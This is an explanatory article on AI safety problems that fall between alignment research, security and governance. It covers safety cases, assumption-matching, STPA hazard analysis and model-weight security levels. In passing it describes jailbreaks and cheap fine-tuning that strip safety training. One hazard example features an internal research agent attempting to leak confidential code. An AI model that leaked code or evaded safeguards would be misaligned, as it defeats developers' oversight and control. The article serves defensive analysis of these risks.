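# AI safety problems that fall between alignment research, security and governance

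## What is an unowned safety problem?

An unowned safety problem is an AI safety problem that each relevant group treats as another group's responsibility, so nobody with the authority and means to act is working on it. The groups come mostly from three fields. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI security protects AI systems and their surroundings against attackers, including a model that acts outside its instructions. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and institutions through which people decide how to build and use AI.

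Alignment researchers produce a trained model and some evidence about how it behaves, security teams produce a protected system, and lawmakers or standards bodies produce rules. None of these is much use alone. A model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon gives little protection once a thief can copy and retrain it. Servers stay secure only while the model running on them follows its instructions. A rule requiring companies to prevent some behaviour works only if somebody knows how to prevent it and how to check that it has been prevented.

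### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. One way to change it is fine-tuning, in which the developer or someone else trains the finished model further on new data. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Safeguards are all measures against harmful use, including safety training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts.

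Filters and account bans run on the AI company's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model's weights. Safety training is part of the weights, but anyone who has them can undo it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security field, cites work in which fine-tuning on relatively few examples removed a model's safeguards and left its capabilities intact. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a later fix to such a model works only where the people building on it choose to install it.

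An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email. The provider is the company that develops a model or AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot for its patients. A company can change roles. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a downstream business that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

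A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AI developers took the idea from engineers who certify finished applications. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), which compares those engineers with the people who work on the models themselves, questions how strongly anyone without full visibility into a model could argue that it cannot do harm. Deployers usually see less of a model than its provider does, so they are in an even weaker position to argue this.

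### "Safety" and "security"

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent: AI safety is about avoiding unintended harm, and AI security is about withstanding deliberate attack. It illustrates this with an example from cryptography. Alice sends Bob a message m with a checksum, CRC(m), which Bob recomputes when he receives it. The checksum detects errors caused by noise, but an attacker who rewrites the message can recompute it too. To detect that tampering, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob hold. In both cases Bob compares two values and accepts the message if they match, so the two checks look much alike to him.

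In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) find the same split in the mathematics of machine learning. Safety training usually minimises the average loss over a fixed set of examples, while security work minimises the largest loss an adversary can inflict. A low average loss is very weak evidence that the largest loss is also low. A fault that accident would trigger once in a million uses adds almost nothing to the average, but it may be a total failure in security terms because an attacker who controls the trigger can cause it every time.

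Usage is not settled, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which includes much of what Lin and colleagues would call security. The phrase "AI safety problem" also uses "safety" in this broad sense. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*, and American officials working on nuclear cooperation had to specify which they meant. Qi and colleagues imagine how the confusion could hurt AI policy. In their scenario, academics call for "AI safety" rules, assuming the rules will cover security. Policymakers who are used to separating the two write rules about accidents and leave out security, even though the academics believe they asked for it.

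A boundary between two fields does not by itself leave a problem unowned. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a programme for exactly that.

### How the "if" gets lost

Nobody can work on all of a large problem at once, so each team assumes some of it away. A respectable way to do this is to state the assumptions explicitly. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a developer argues from numbered assumptions that an AI assistant keeps the risk of misuse below a set threshold. One assumption is that the public release of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) does not change how often people try to misuse the assistant. Readers may well find that hard to believe, but they can challenge it because it is stated.

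A safety result may have the form "safe if A holds". Someone summarises it for a board, someone else cites the summary to a regulator, and at some point the condition is dropped, because it was never the interesting part and the people repeating the result did not have to think about it. The regulator is then told only that the system is safe. This can happen without anyone lying or even being careless.

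An outside assumption is a condition that a safety argument, law or security plan needs in order to hold, and that its authors leave to others to secure. Outside assumptions are unavoidable and mostly harmless. Write each team's result as "if A, then C". An assumption in one team's A is covered when another team delivers it as a C: the alignment researchers assume that the weights stay private, and the security team keeps them private. The trouble is an A that is nobody's C. (Safety engineers have systematic ways of hunting for these.)

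Another, less obvious failure occurs when two teams each rely on the other's work. Suppose the safety training works if nobody tampers with the weights, and the plan for protecting the weights works if the model follows its instructions. Both statements can be true even if nothing establishes that nobody will tamper with the weights or that the model will follow its instructions. Safety and security do depend on each other in practice. Lin and colleagues describe security breaches that cause safety failures, and safety flaws that give attackers a way in.

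AI failures are also harder to trace than, say, bridge failures. A bridge builder can usually trace a crack to a girder and the girder to a supplier. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) treats AI development as a graph in which each component is built from earlier ones, and points out that quite different sets of upstream contributions can produce a final component with the same behaviour. Working backwards from the behaviour therefore gives no unique answer about who contributed what, so it may not be possible to divide the effects among the companies that shared the work.

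Engineers interviewed by Widder and Nafus (2023) took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and potentially ignored harm elsewhere in the supply chain, according to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports interviews in which practitioners had blurred responsibilities and could see little of the decisions made upstream. It calls this an "accountability horizon". The review also found relatively little research on supply chains, so this evidence comes from a fairly small number of interviews.

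### Four situations that look alike

A safety problem on which nobody is making progress may be in any of four conditions, and the remedy depends on which.

A safety problem can be unowned because nobody ever assigned it. The US Food and Drug Administration had risk-management rules for the safety of medical devices, but a manufacturer could follow them properly without considering cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues recount that the agency had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered it, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

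Sometimes a safety problem is unowned because two groups each believe the other is responsible for it. According to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), engineers may focus on the quality of their product and expect managers or liability officers to deal with its wider effects, while managers see their own duty as good products and revenue. If those managers also assume the engineers would have raised any serious concern, each group waits for the other to act.

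A problem can also go unowned when both groups know about it and both deny responsibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, where every participant can plausibly blame another. The law can make denying responsibility sensible. Qi and colleagues note that in the United States, a company whose users break through its safeguards may escape liability for the resulting harm, partly because the industry has no settled best practice that the company could have violated.

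A problem can also have an owner who lacks the means to solve it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise of controls that will make its weights extremely hard to steal for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The developer has accepted responsibility for the problem, but by saying "eventually" it concedes that it cannot yet protect its weights this well against states.

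This developer's problem is hard but already has an owner. It needs money and research, and assigning it again wouldn't help. The other cases are unowned. If nobody has assigned the problem, somebody can assign it. If each side thinks the other is responsible, one frank meeting might be enough. If both sides deny responsibility, a meeting won't help, because both already know that neither accepts the problem, and it takes a contract, a law or a court to make them act.

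Some cases are harder to classify. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes rules that make the business using an AI system responsible even for risks that arise from how several suppliers' parts interact and that surface only in use. Such a problem has an owner on paper, but *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that naming a company as owner of a system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. If the business cannot fix the problem and nobody else can either, the problem is simply hard. If a supplier could fix it but points to the business's formal responsibility, the problem is disclaimed, even though it has a nominal owner.

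Related research examines who is accountable for harm after it has happened. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions under which no one can be held accountable for what an AI system does into 20 themes, some within organisations and some between them. These accountability gaps overlap with unowned problems but differ from them, because a court may well find someone to blame for a harm that nobody had been working to prevent.

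### Does anybody hold the criticised view?

This assumes that specialists leave parts of the problem to others, which people in the field dispute. Stephen Casper, a technical researcher who helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, argues that AI safety circles treat safety as a technical puzzle to be solved once. He thinks this is partly because technical people like well-posed problems and partly because the framing suits the companies that build AI. He argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and he doubts both conditions. He points out that nuclear technology already does what its users want, yet the danger of nuclear war remains. He would prioritize government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness.

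A commenter who works on technical alignment replied that practically every alignment researcher they could think of talks about governance and competitive pressure all the time, and asked whom Casper had in mind. Casper answered that he meant what people do, not what they say. The commenter objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had left technical alignment for governance, and that a prominent careers organisation was steering people into both, in roughly equal numbers by the commenter's guess. The commenter added that if "the AI safety community" means the people who do technical work, then they do technical work by definition. A second researcher wrote that they worked on the technical side because they were better at it, and gave nearly all their donations to governance.

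The commenters seem to be right about what people believe, since Casper named nobody who thinks that alignment is enough. But his fallback claim, about how people act, has some merit. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that governs what they do. They expect many AI safety researchers would agree that the field covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but they also collect evidence that the same community often treats work on bias or privacy as marginal. So researchers can sincerely hold a broad view of the field while acting on a narrower one.

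The way to find unowned problems is to ask what a piece of work needs from outside to be useful, and whether anyone is supplying it. Researchers' beliefs and the field's overall balance of effort are weaker guides. If the researcher who donates to governance has a method that works only while the weights stay private, it fails when the weights leak, however well they understand this. A colleague who has never thought about theft does no harm by that if a competent security team has. In the first commenter's analogy, one group designs high-containment laboratories, another presses people to use them, and a third argues against running the most dangerous experiments at all. All three jobs need doing, though no one has to do them all.

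Some technical agendas list what they need from other fields, so not all alignment researchers overlook security. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for hardening the systems around a model and detecting attempts to copy its weights. But listing a need does not give a team the responsibility or budget to meet it.

Casper and the commenters still disagree about what AI will be like, and a list of who is responsible for what cannot settle that. Casper thinks it more likely than not that alignment techniques are already good enough, while the first commenter expects future systems to be much harder to align. Another commenter expects much smarter systems to make most of today's institutional problems go away, which Casper does not.

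## How can an unowned problem be found?

The methods for finding unowned problems come from other fields, mostly safety engineering, software verification and military planning. This section illustrates them with the claim that a chat assistant will not help a novice build a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

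### Reading a safety case for its assumptions

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a hypothetical developer argues that its assistant could add to the risk of misuse only by helping novices along one particular pathway, that its safeguards keep that help below a threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

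To measure the safeguards, the developer pays a red team (people hired to attack the system) to get round them, and records how long this takes. The result goes into a formula for expected yearly harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The safeguards affect p(t). Someone who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests when nothing is in the way. Safeguards add E(r), the time spent evading them, so

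p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The safeguards delay novices, and some give up, but those who persist eventually reach the same chance of success. All the protection therefore comes from E(r). If a novice can skip the evasion, E(r) is zero and the safeguards achieve nothing. An unfiltered copy of the model or a forgotten route into the service where the filters don't run would allow this, and red-teaming the main product would reveal neither.

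The claim that the safeguards will stay in place has to rule out such cases. The developer supports it with its own procedural commitments and one sentence saying that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That is acceptable in a worked example, but a reader of a real safety case should ask who checked the sentence about outsiders.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even from good evidence. For example, it may be true that no outsider will remove a company's safeguards, but it doesn't follow that the safeguards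 will stay in place, because a team inside the company could launch a new product without them. A missing outside assumption is usually a defeater of this third kind, so the conclusion can be false even when every specialist's evidence is sound.

Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, makes a systematic search for defeaters compulsory (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). The people making the case also record the defeaters they have answered and keep the argument as close to strict deduction as they can. Deduction helps because a step is valid only if its author has written down every condition it needs, so a missing condition shows up as a gap in the argument.

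*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on an argument that a model cannot meaningfully help with cyberattacks. The argument partly relies on the claim that monitoring would detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack within a day. The monitoring might draw on criminal chat groups and reports shared by other firms' security centres. But victims sometimes keep serious attacks quiet, or don't notice them. The developer's safety case therefore depends on other companies noticing and reporting attacks, which the developer can't make them do. Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 had no obvious category for doubts about conditions outside a developer's control, and proposed one called "contextual doubt".

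They also recommend searching in three stages. The team that wrote the safety case first imagines that it has failed and asks why. Colleagues who did not write it then look for flaws in it, and outsiders do the same after them. They recommend this because people writing a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. For unowned problems, the outsider's field also matters, since a second alignment researcher may share the first one's assumptions about security.

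The drawback of listing assumptions is that there are always more to add, such as that the staff are honest, the clocks are right and the power stays on. Each addition also makes the whole case harder to support. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with seven independent parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With seventy parts, each would need about 99.93%.

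### Matching assumptions against guarantees

Software engineers face a similar problem when they verify a program made of many components. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove a conditional statement about each component M: if its surroundings satisfy A, then M guarantees G. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩. From

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

they conclude that M₁ and M₂ running together guarantee G. The word "true" means that M₂ needs nothing from its surroundings.

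In AI safety, an assumption that one team makes and no other team guarantees may be an unowned problem. The guarantee has to match the assumption exactly. For example, if a team assumes that nobody can steal a model's weights, a guarantee that amateurs cannot steal them is not enough.

The method also clarifies when two teams can rely on each other, which requires extra conditions. Typically, both guarantees must hold at the start, and each must hold at the next moment provided the other has held up to now. Neither can then be the first to fail. For alignment and security, this means someone must check at launch that the weights are intact and that the model follows its instructions. The model must also not start misbehaving on its own while the weights are untouched, which no alignment team can currently guarantee.

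A checklist by Barrett and colleagues includes a weaker test, which is whether the assumptions in different safety cases are compatible. Passing this test isn't enough, because an alignment team and a policy team may both assume that the weights are private when neither team is keeping them private.

Matching works only on what people have written down, and people in AI seldom write things down in a form that allows comparison. For example, "The model follows its instructions" is far vaguer than a software component's specification. The documents being compared may also have different authors. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to integrate them.

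### Finding out who can act

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and the car industry, examines how people and machines control a system. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, with arrows for the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask whether a hazard could arise if the controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Finally, they work out how each of these errors could happen.

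*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI company that uses an agent for its own research and fears that the agent will leak confidential code. Mylius works through one of the 18 hazards in the threat model. One error this exposes is a late shutdown, in which staff detect an attempted leak but leave the agent running. Mylius lists as one possible cause that security staff may lack the authority to order a shutdown when research leaders resist. A review of the technical assumptions could easily miss this cause, because the alarm and the off switch both work.

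An analyst can look for unowned problems by asking who is entitled to give each command in the diagram. If nobody is, the analyst has found a possible unowned problem. Commands that two teams can give are also worth checking, since each team may wait for the other, or one may undo the other's work. For example, if the abuse team can ban a customer and the sales team can reinstate one, both teams can do their jobs while nobody is responsible for keeping a dangerous customer out. It is just as useful to check the feedback arrows, because a team cannot respond to failures it never hears about.

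The evidence for STPA in AI is encouraging but thin. Mylius compared STPA's results with a published sketch of a safety case that was never meant to be exhaustive, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same things. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that an STPA-based analysis can detect sources of harm in both the development and the operation of AI systems. Outside AI safety, two Google engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects and said that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

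STPA's main limitation is that it can miss problems that cross the boundary of the analyst's diagram. Mylius drew the boundary around a single company and covered only the period after deployment. An analysis with that boundary can find a problem that falls between research and security staff, but not one that falls between the company and a regulator. Mylius suggests widening the diagram to include regulators and suppliers of computing power. An outside analyst would need their cooperation, or at least a good idea of how they work.

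### Deciding which assumptions matter

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's assumptions were failing. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then identify which ones are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change if it were false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false during the life of the plan.

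The list of assumptions only needs to include those that safety depends on. For example, an AI assistant's safety may depend on filters covering every route of access, an assumption that a new product could easily break. The list can leave out the assumption that the power stays on, because without power the assistant can't help anyone cause harm.

For each assumption that survives, the planners choose signposts, which are events that would indicate it was failing. They also choose shaping actions to help keep it true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. A signpost is useless unless somebody is watching for it, so every surviving assumption needs both an owner and someone to watch for its signposts.

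The method depends on what the planners consider plausible, and it works best when the people who made the plan can also act on the warnings, as an army staff usually can. In AI, the assumptions behind one safety claim may be spread across several companies and a government, with nobody in charge of the whole plan.

### The chat assistant, row by row

The table applies these questions to the assistant. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* treats the developer as a single actor, so the teams in the "owner" column show only how a large company might plausibly divide the work.

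| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Who would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals the weights | The security team | The misuse case contains only the general judgement that no outsider seems motivated and able to remove the safeguards; details would have to come from the security team | The security team, if it detects the copying; otherwise possibly nobody until someone uses or publishes the copy |
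| Filters run on every route of access | The safeguards team for the main service; for other routes, perhaps whoever launched them | The design calls for a filter on every request, and the red team tests the routes it knows about | Someone who keeps a full list of routes; the filters cannot log requests that bypass them |
| No outsider fine-tunes the model | Nobody named; in practice, the managers who decide whether to sell fine-tuning | No numbered claim in the misuse case covers it | The developer, if the fine-tuning runs on its servers and someone retests the result |
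| The company detects abusive accounts | The abuse team | A separate red team tries to get round identity checks and bans | The abuse team, from the filters' logs; the continuing red team and rewards for reported jailbreaks may catch what the logs miss |

Account abuse has the clearest arrangements, but the abuse team relies on the filters. A user who fools the filters may never appear in the logs that lead to a ban. A company could easily count filters and bans as separate layers of protection, even though the bans depend on the filters.

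Weight theft has an owner too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and OpenAI's safeguards for "High capability" models as combining security controls with measures against misuse, so somebody at each company has seen that the two belong together. Under the hypothetical developer's emergency plan, the developer can restrict access within a month if the safeguards suddenly fail, and in one simulation with example settings the risk took three months to cross the threshold. But the plan doesn't cover theft, because restricting access doesn't affect a copy on someone else's computer.

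The filter and fine-tuning rows need the most attention. A safeguards team may own the filters without being responsible for checking that they cover everything, particularly if other teams can open new routes without asking. The fine-tuning condition could be true at launch because the company doesn't sell fine-tuning, then become false when a manager who has never read the safety case decides to sell it.

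### Asking experts

Researchers can ask specialists what is going undone, instead of starting from a document or diagram. *AI Security Priorities*, by a team mostly from RAND and the AI security company Irregular, drew on more than 20 experts. The team invited 30 people to scoping interviews, held five interviews, and used them to draw up 60 possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts judged how much effort each project would take. The final list had 68 projects.

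The researchers converted the importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so that a 5 counted for ten times as much as a 4. They also searched public sources for serious existing work on each project, and calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The experts rated a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI most important (46.89), just ahead of sharing government intelligence about threats with AI companies (46.75) and frameworks governing how agents interact with the outside world (46.00). A public hub of security guidance scored highest for cost-effectiveness (2.29), but only 8.75 for importance. Protocols for auditing AI companies scored 1.74 for cost-effectiveness, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming scored 1.27. The published top ten for cost-effectiveness leaves out auditing, which would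 have ranked second.

The exact order does not mean much, because one person's rating can change it. The published average for the deterrence strategy is possible only if nine people rated it and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, its average would have dropped by ten points and it would have ranked seventh.

The study's count of existing efforts comes closest to a search for unowned problems, since a project's score halves as soon as one other serious effort exists. But the count measures how neglected a problem is, not whether anyone owns it. Dozens of researchers may work on a problem while nobody has the authority to act on their results. The study's researchers also concede that they could not count confidential work, and companies and governments presumably do a good deal of it.

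A survey like this is probably better at ranking known problems than at finding new ones, because experts can name only problems they have thought of. These experts also came largely through the researchers' professional networks. Still, the ten projects they rated most cost-effective included work at the boundaries between fields, such as studying how an AI system might attack the computers that host it and clarifying how AI security relates to alignment.

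The study discloses conflicts of interest. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing, and two of them co-founded it and hold shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. RAND gave the disclosures to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The importance and effort ratings came from the invited experts, so the high scores for auditing and red-teaming don't show that Irregular tilted the result, but they still need to be confirmed by people who don't sell those services.

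### A test for calling a problem unowned

All these methods produce candidates. To decide whether a candidate really is unowned, an investigator can put four questions:

1. Which claim that people rely on would fail if this condition failed?
2. Does any group that could secure the condition accept responsibility for it, and can it name a person?
3. Does that person have the authority and the means to act? If not, does anyone else?
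4. What has that person's team done about it recently? A test result, a repair or a budget would count.

If no claim depends on the condition, there is no safety problem. If a group accepts responsibility, can act and can show work on the problem, the problem is owned, even if progress is slow. If the person named as responsible cannot act, the problem is unowned when another group could act but declines. If nobody could act, the problem is hard rather than unowned.

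Older safety industries keep records that would answer some of these questions. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and hazard logs that an organisation can use to allocate actions. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise. The fourth question is included for this reason, since entering a name in a log takes little effort.

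An outsider can seldom complete the test, because the answers are often confidential. An outsider can usually establish that no group has publicly accepted the problem, but this is weaker than showing that no group owns it. A single team that comes forward with authority, money and recent work on the problem refutes the claim that it is unowned.

In the example, account abuse and weight theft both have owners, though weight theft is hard to prevent. Filter coverage has an owner if someone keeps the full list of routes and can block the launch of any route that isn't on it. Outside fine-tuning is the best candidate for an unowned problem, but a company that doesn't offer it could close the gap with little effort by stating this in the safety case and naming the person who must approve any change.

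## Do safety arguments assume that model weights cannot be stolen?

Any argument that safeguards keep a dangerous model safe assumes that the model's weights cannot be stolen, because most safeguards run on the developer's servers and would not apply to a stolen copy. Developers know this, and their security teams work to prevent theft. But developers do not promise to stop the most capable attackers, and it is much less clear who is responsible for stopping them.

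### What survives a theft

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three arguments that a safety case for an advanced model can use: that the model lacks the dangerous ability (an inability argument), that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the ability (a control argument), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (an alignment argument).

Control arguments fail once somebody copies the weights, because the copy comes without filters, monitoring or account bans. RAND writes that a thief gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model. Alignment arguments hold until the thief retrains the copy, which can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing.

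An inability argument still holds after a theft, since copying a model doesn't make it more capable. It holds only until someone improves the copy, perhaps by fine-tuning it on specialist data or giving it better tools. A developer can test this by trying to improve the model as a thief might. OpenAI did so with its gpt-oss open-weight models, and Bengio and colleagues note that the maliciously fine-tuned versions reportedly stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability. But such a result goes out of date because fine-tuning methods improve and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

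Some models inside an AI company have no safeguards for a thief to remove. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how developers protect the models they use internally, describes "helpful-only" versions without built-in safeguards, which staff use for research and safety tests. Developers also train some versions to be as dangerous as possible, to find out how much harm a released model could do if someone misused it. A safety case for the public product can easily leave these versions out, but a thief would probably prefer them.

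### Why the assumption matters more than it used to

Until the spring of 2025, AI companies mostly argued that their models were safe because they were not capable of causing serious harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. The companies then had to prevent extremists from misusing the models through their own services and from obtaining the weights.

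Anthropic addresses misuse and theft together in ASL-3, its set of protections for such models. Its report on ASL-3 sets out a deployment standard, which covers misuse, and a security standard, which covers theft.

Stein-Perlman thinks the companies' arguments still overlook the possibility that extremists could get the weights from a state that stole them. The companies say their models could help extremists but not states, which seems to justify leaving states out of the security claim. But a state that steals the weights might sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. The misuse argument assumes that no extremist will ever have the weights, while a security team that can stop criminals but not states guarantees only that no extremist will steal them directly from the company.

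### The five security levels

Most discussions of weight theft use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale grades a system by the attackers it can withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
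| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The very best of those institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The definition of SL5 is weaker than it may sound, because it requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations.

Attackers have 38 meaningfully distinct ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A developer therefore can't reach a security level by buying a single product, and a system that defends very well against 37 of these attacks may still lose its weights to the other one.

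In October 2024, Anthropic planned ASL-3 controls to defend model weights against criminals and some insiders. Staff would need approval, a stated reason and a hardware key to reach the weights, and their access would be temporary. Every work computer would run only approved software. Security staff would plant fake weights that raised an alarm when someone accessed them, and would search the offices for listening devices.

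SL4 requires more of this in hardware. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them out would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. SL4 requires the hardware to enforce the limit because an attacker who has taken over the network might lift a limit set in the network's software. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a limit of this kind, enforced in the network. The risk report also describes a rule that only listed programs may run, which is already an SL4 measure.

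*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading developers are at roughly SL3 overall. Stein-Perlman considered SL3 appropriate for the models of August 2025, because criminals who stole them might publish them, but he thought only Anthropic's security claims, if true, would amount to SL3.

### What the developers promise

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and eleven of the policies covered weight security, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The exception was the South Korean company Naver.

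Anthropic has been fairly open about which attackers it does not claim to stop. Its ASL-3 standard aims for high protection against "most attackers", but it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. The only insiders it originally excluded were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

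Anthropic began applying ASL-3 that same month. Stein-Perlman presumes the company changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one, though his only evidence is the timing. His other objection is stronger. The exclusion covers insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, probably a lot of people. Many outside attackers can hack an employee's account or computer, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those outsiders.

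In the same policy, Anthropic promised that a later standard, ASL-4, would protect the weights against states. Anthropic (2026) explained in February why it had rewritten the policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company said some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. It also said that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply with them, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

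That seems a fair reason not to promise the impossible. But it means the strongest protections are now partly a recommendation to the industry as a whole, which has no single security team to implement them.

Anthropic sets out its security plans in a separate roadmap of public but non-binding goals. In the October 2026 edition, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if both dates hold, the models most worth stealing could arrive several months before the main security goal is due.

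OpenAI has said that it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, without specifying which attackers it can stop. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman guessed that its security was slightly better than SL2. Unlike many policies, OpenAI's requires extra security for models with "Critical" capabilities while they are still in development. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the details of this requirement are vague or missing.

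Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly and gives reasons for choosing them. In 2025 it said it had reached SL2. Stein-Perlman found this claim credible but considered SL2 inadequate for DeepMind's current models. The highest level DeepMind recommended at that time was SL4, for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. But DeepMind describes these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

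xAI claimed that its security was good enough to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". Stein-Perlman calls this very implausible, since xAI gave no evidence and even Google doesn't claim as much. Meta's policy would restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts, but says little about how. Theft matters less for the models whose weights Meta publishes, of course.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades these policies as written. Amazon scored 74% for describing actual security measures, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. The order was very different for stating how much protection a model needs at each level of capability, where Meta and DeepMind scored 75% each and OpenAI came last with 10%. Meta's policy is therefore much more specific about the protection its models need than about how to provide it, and the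 reverse is true of OpenAI's.

No company proved that its measures were sufficient. Amazon came closest, scoring 50%, because it checks some of its controls mathematically. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside verification, and each scored 25% for it.

These grades assess published documents, and a company with excellent security might publish little about it. Anthropic, for example, removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. They are still useful for judging safety arguments, because outsiders asked to believe that the weights are safe have little other evidence.

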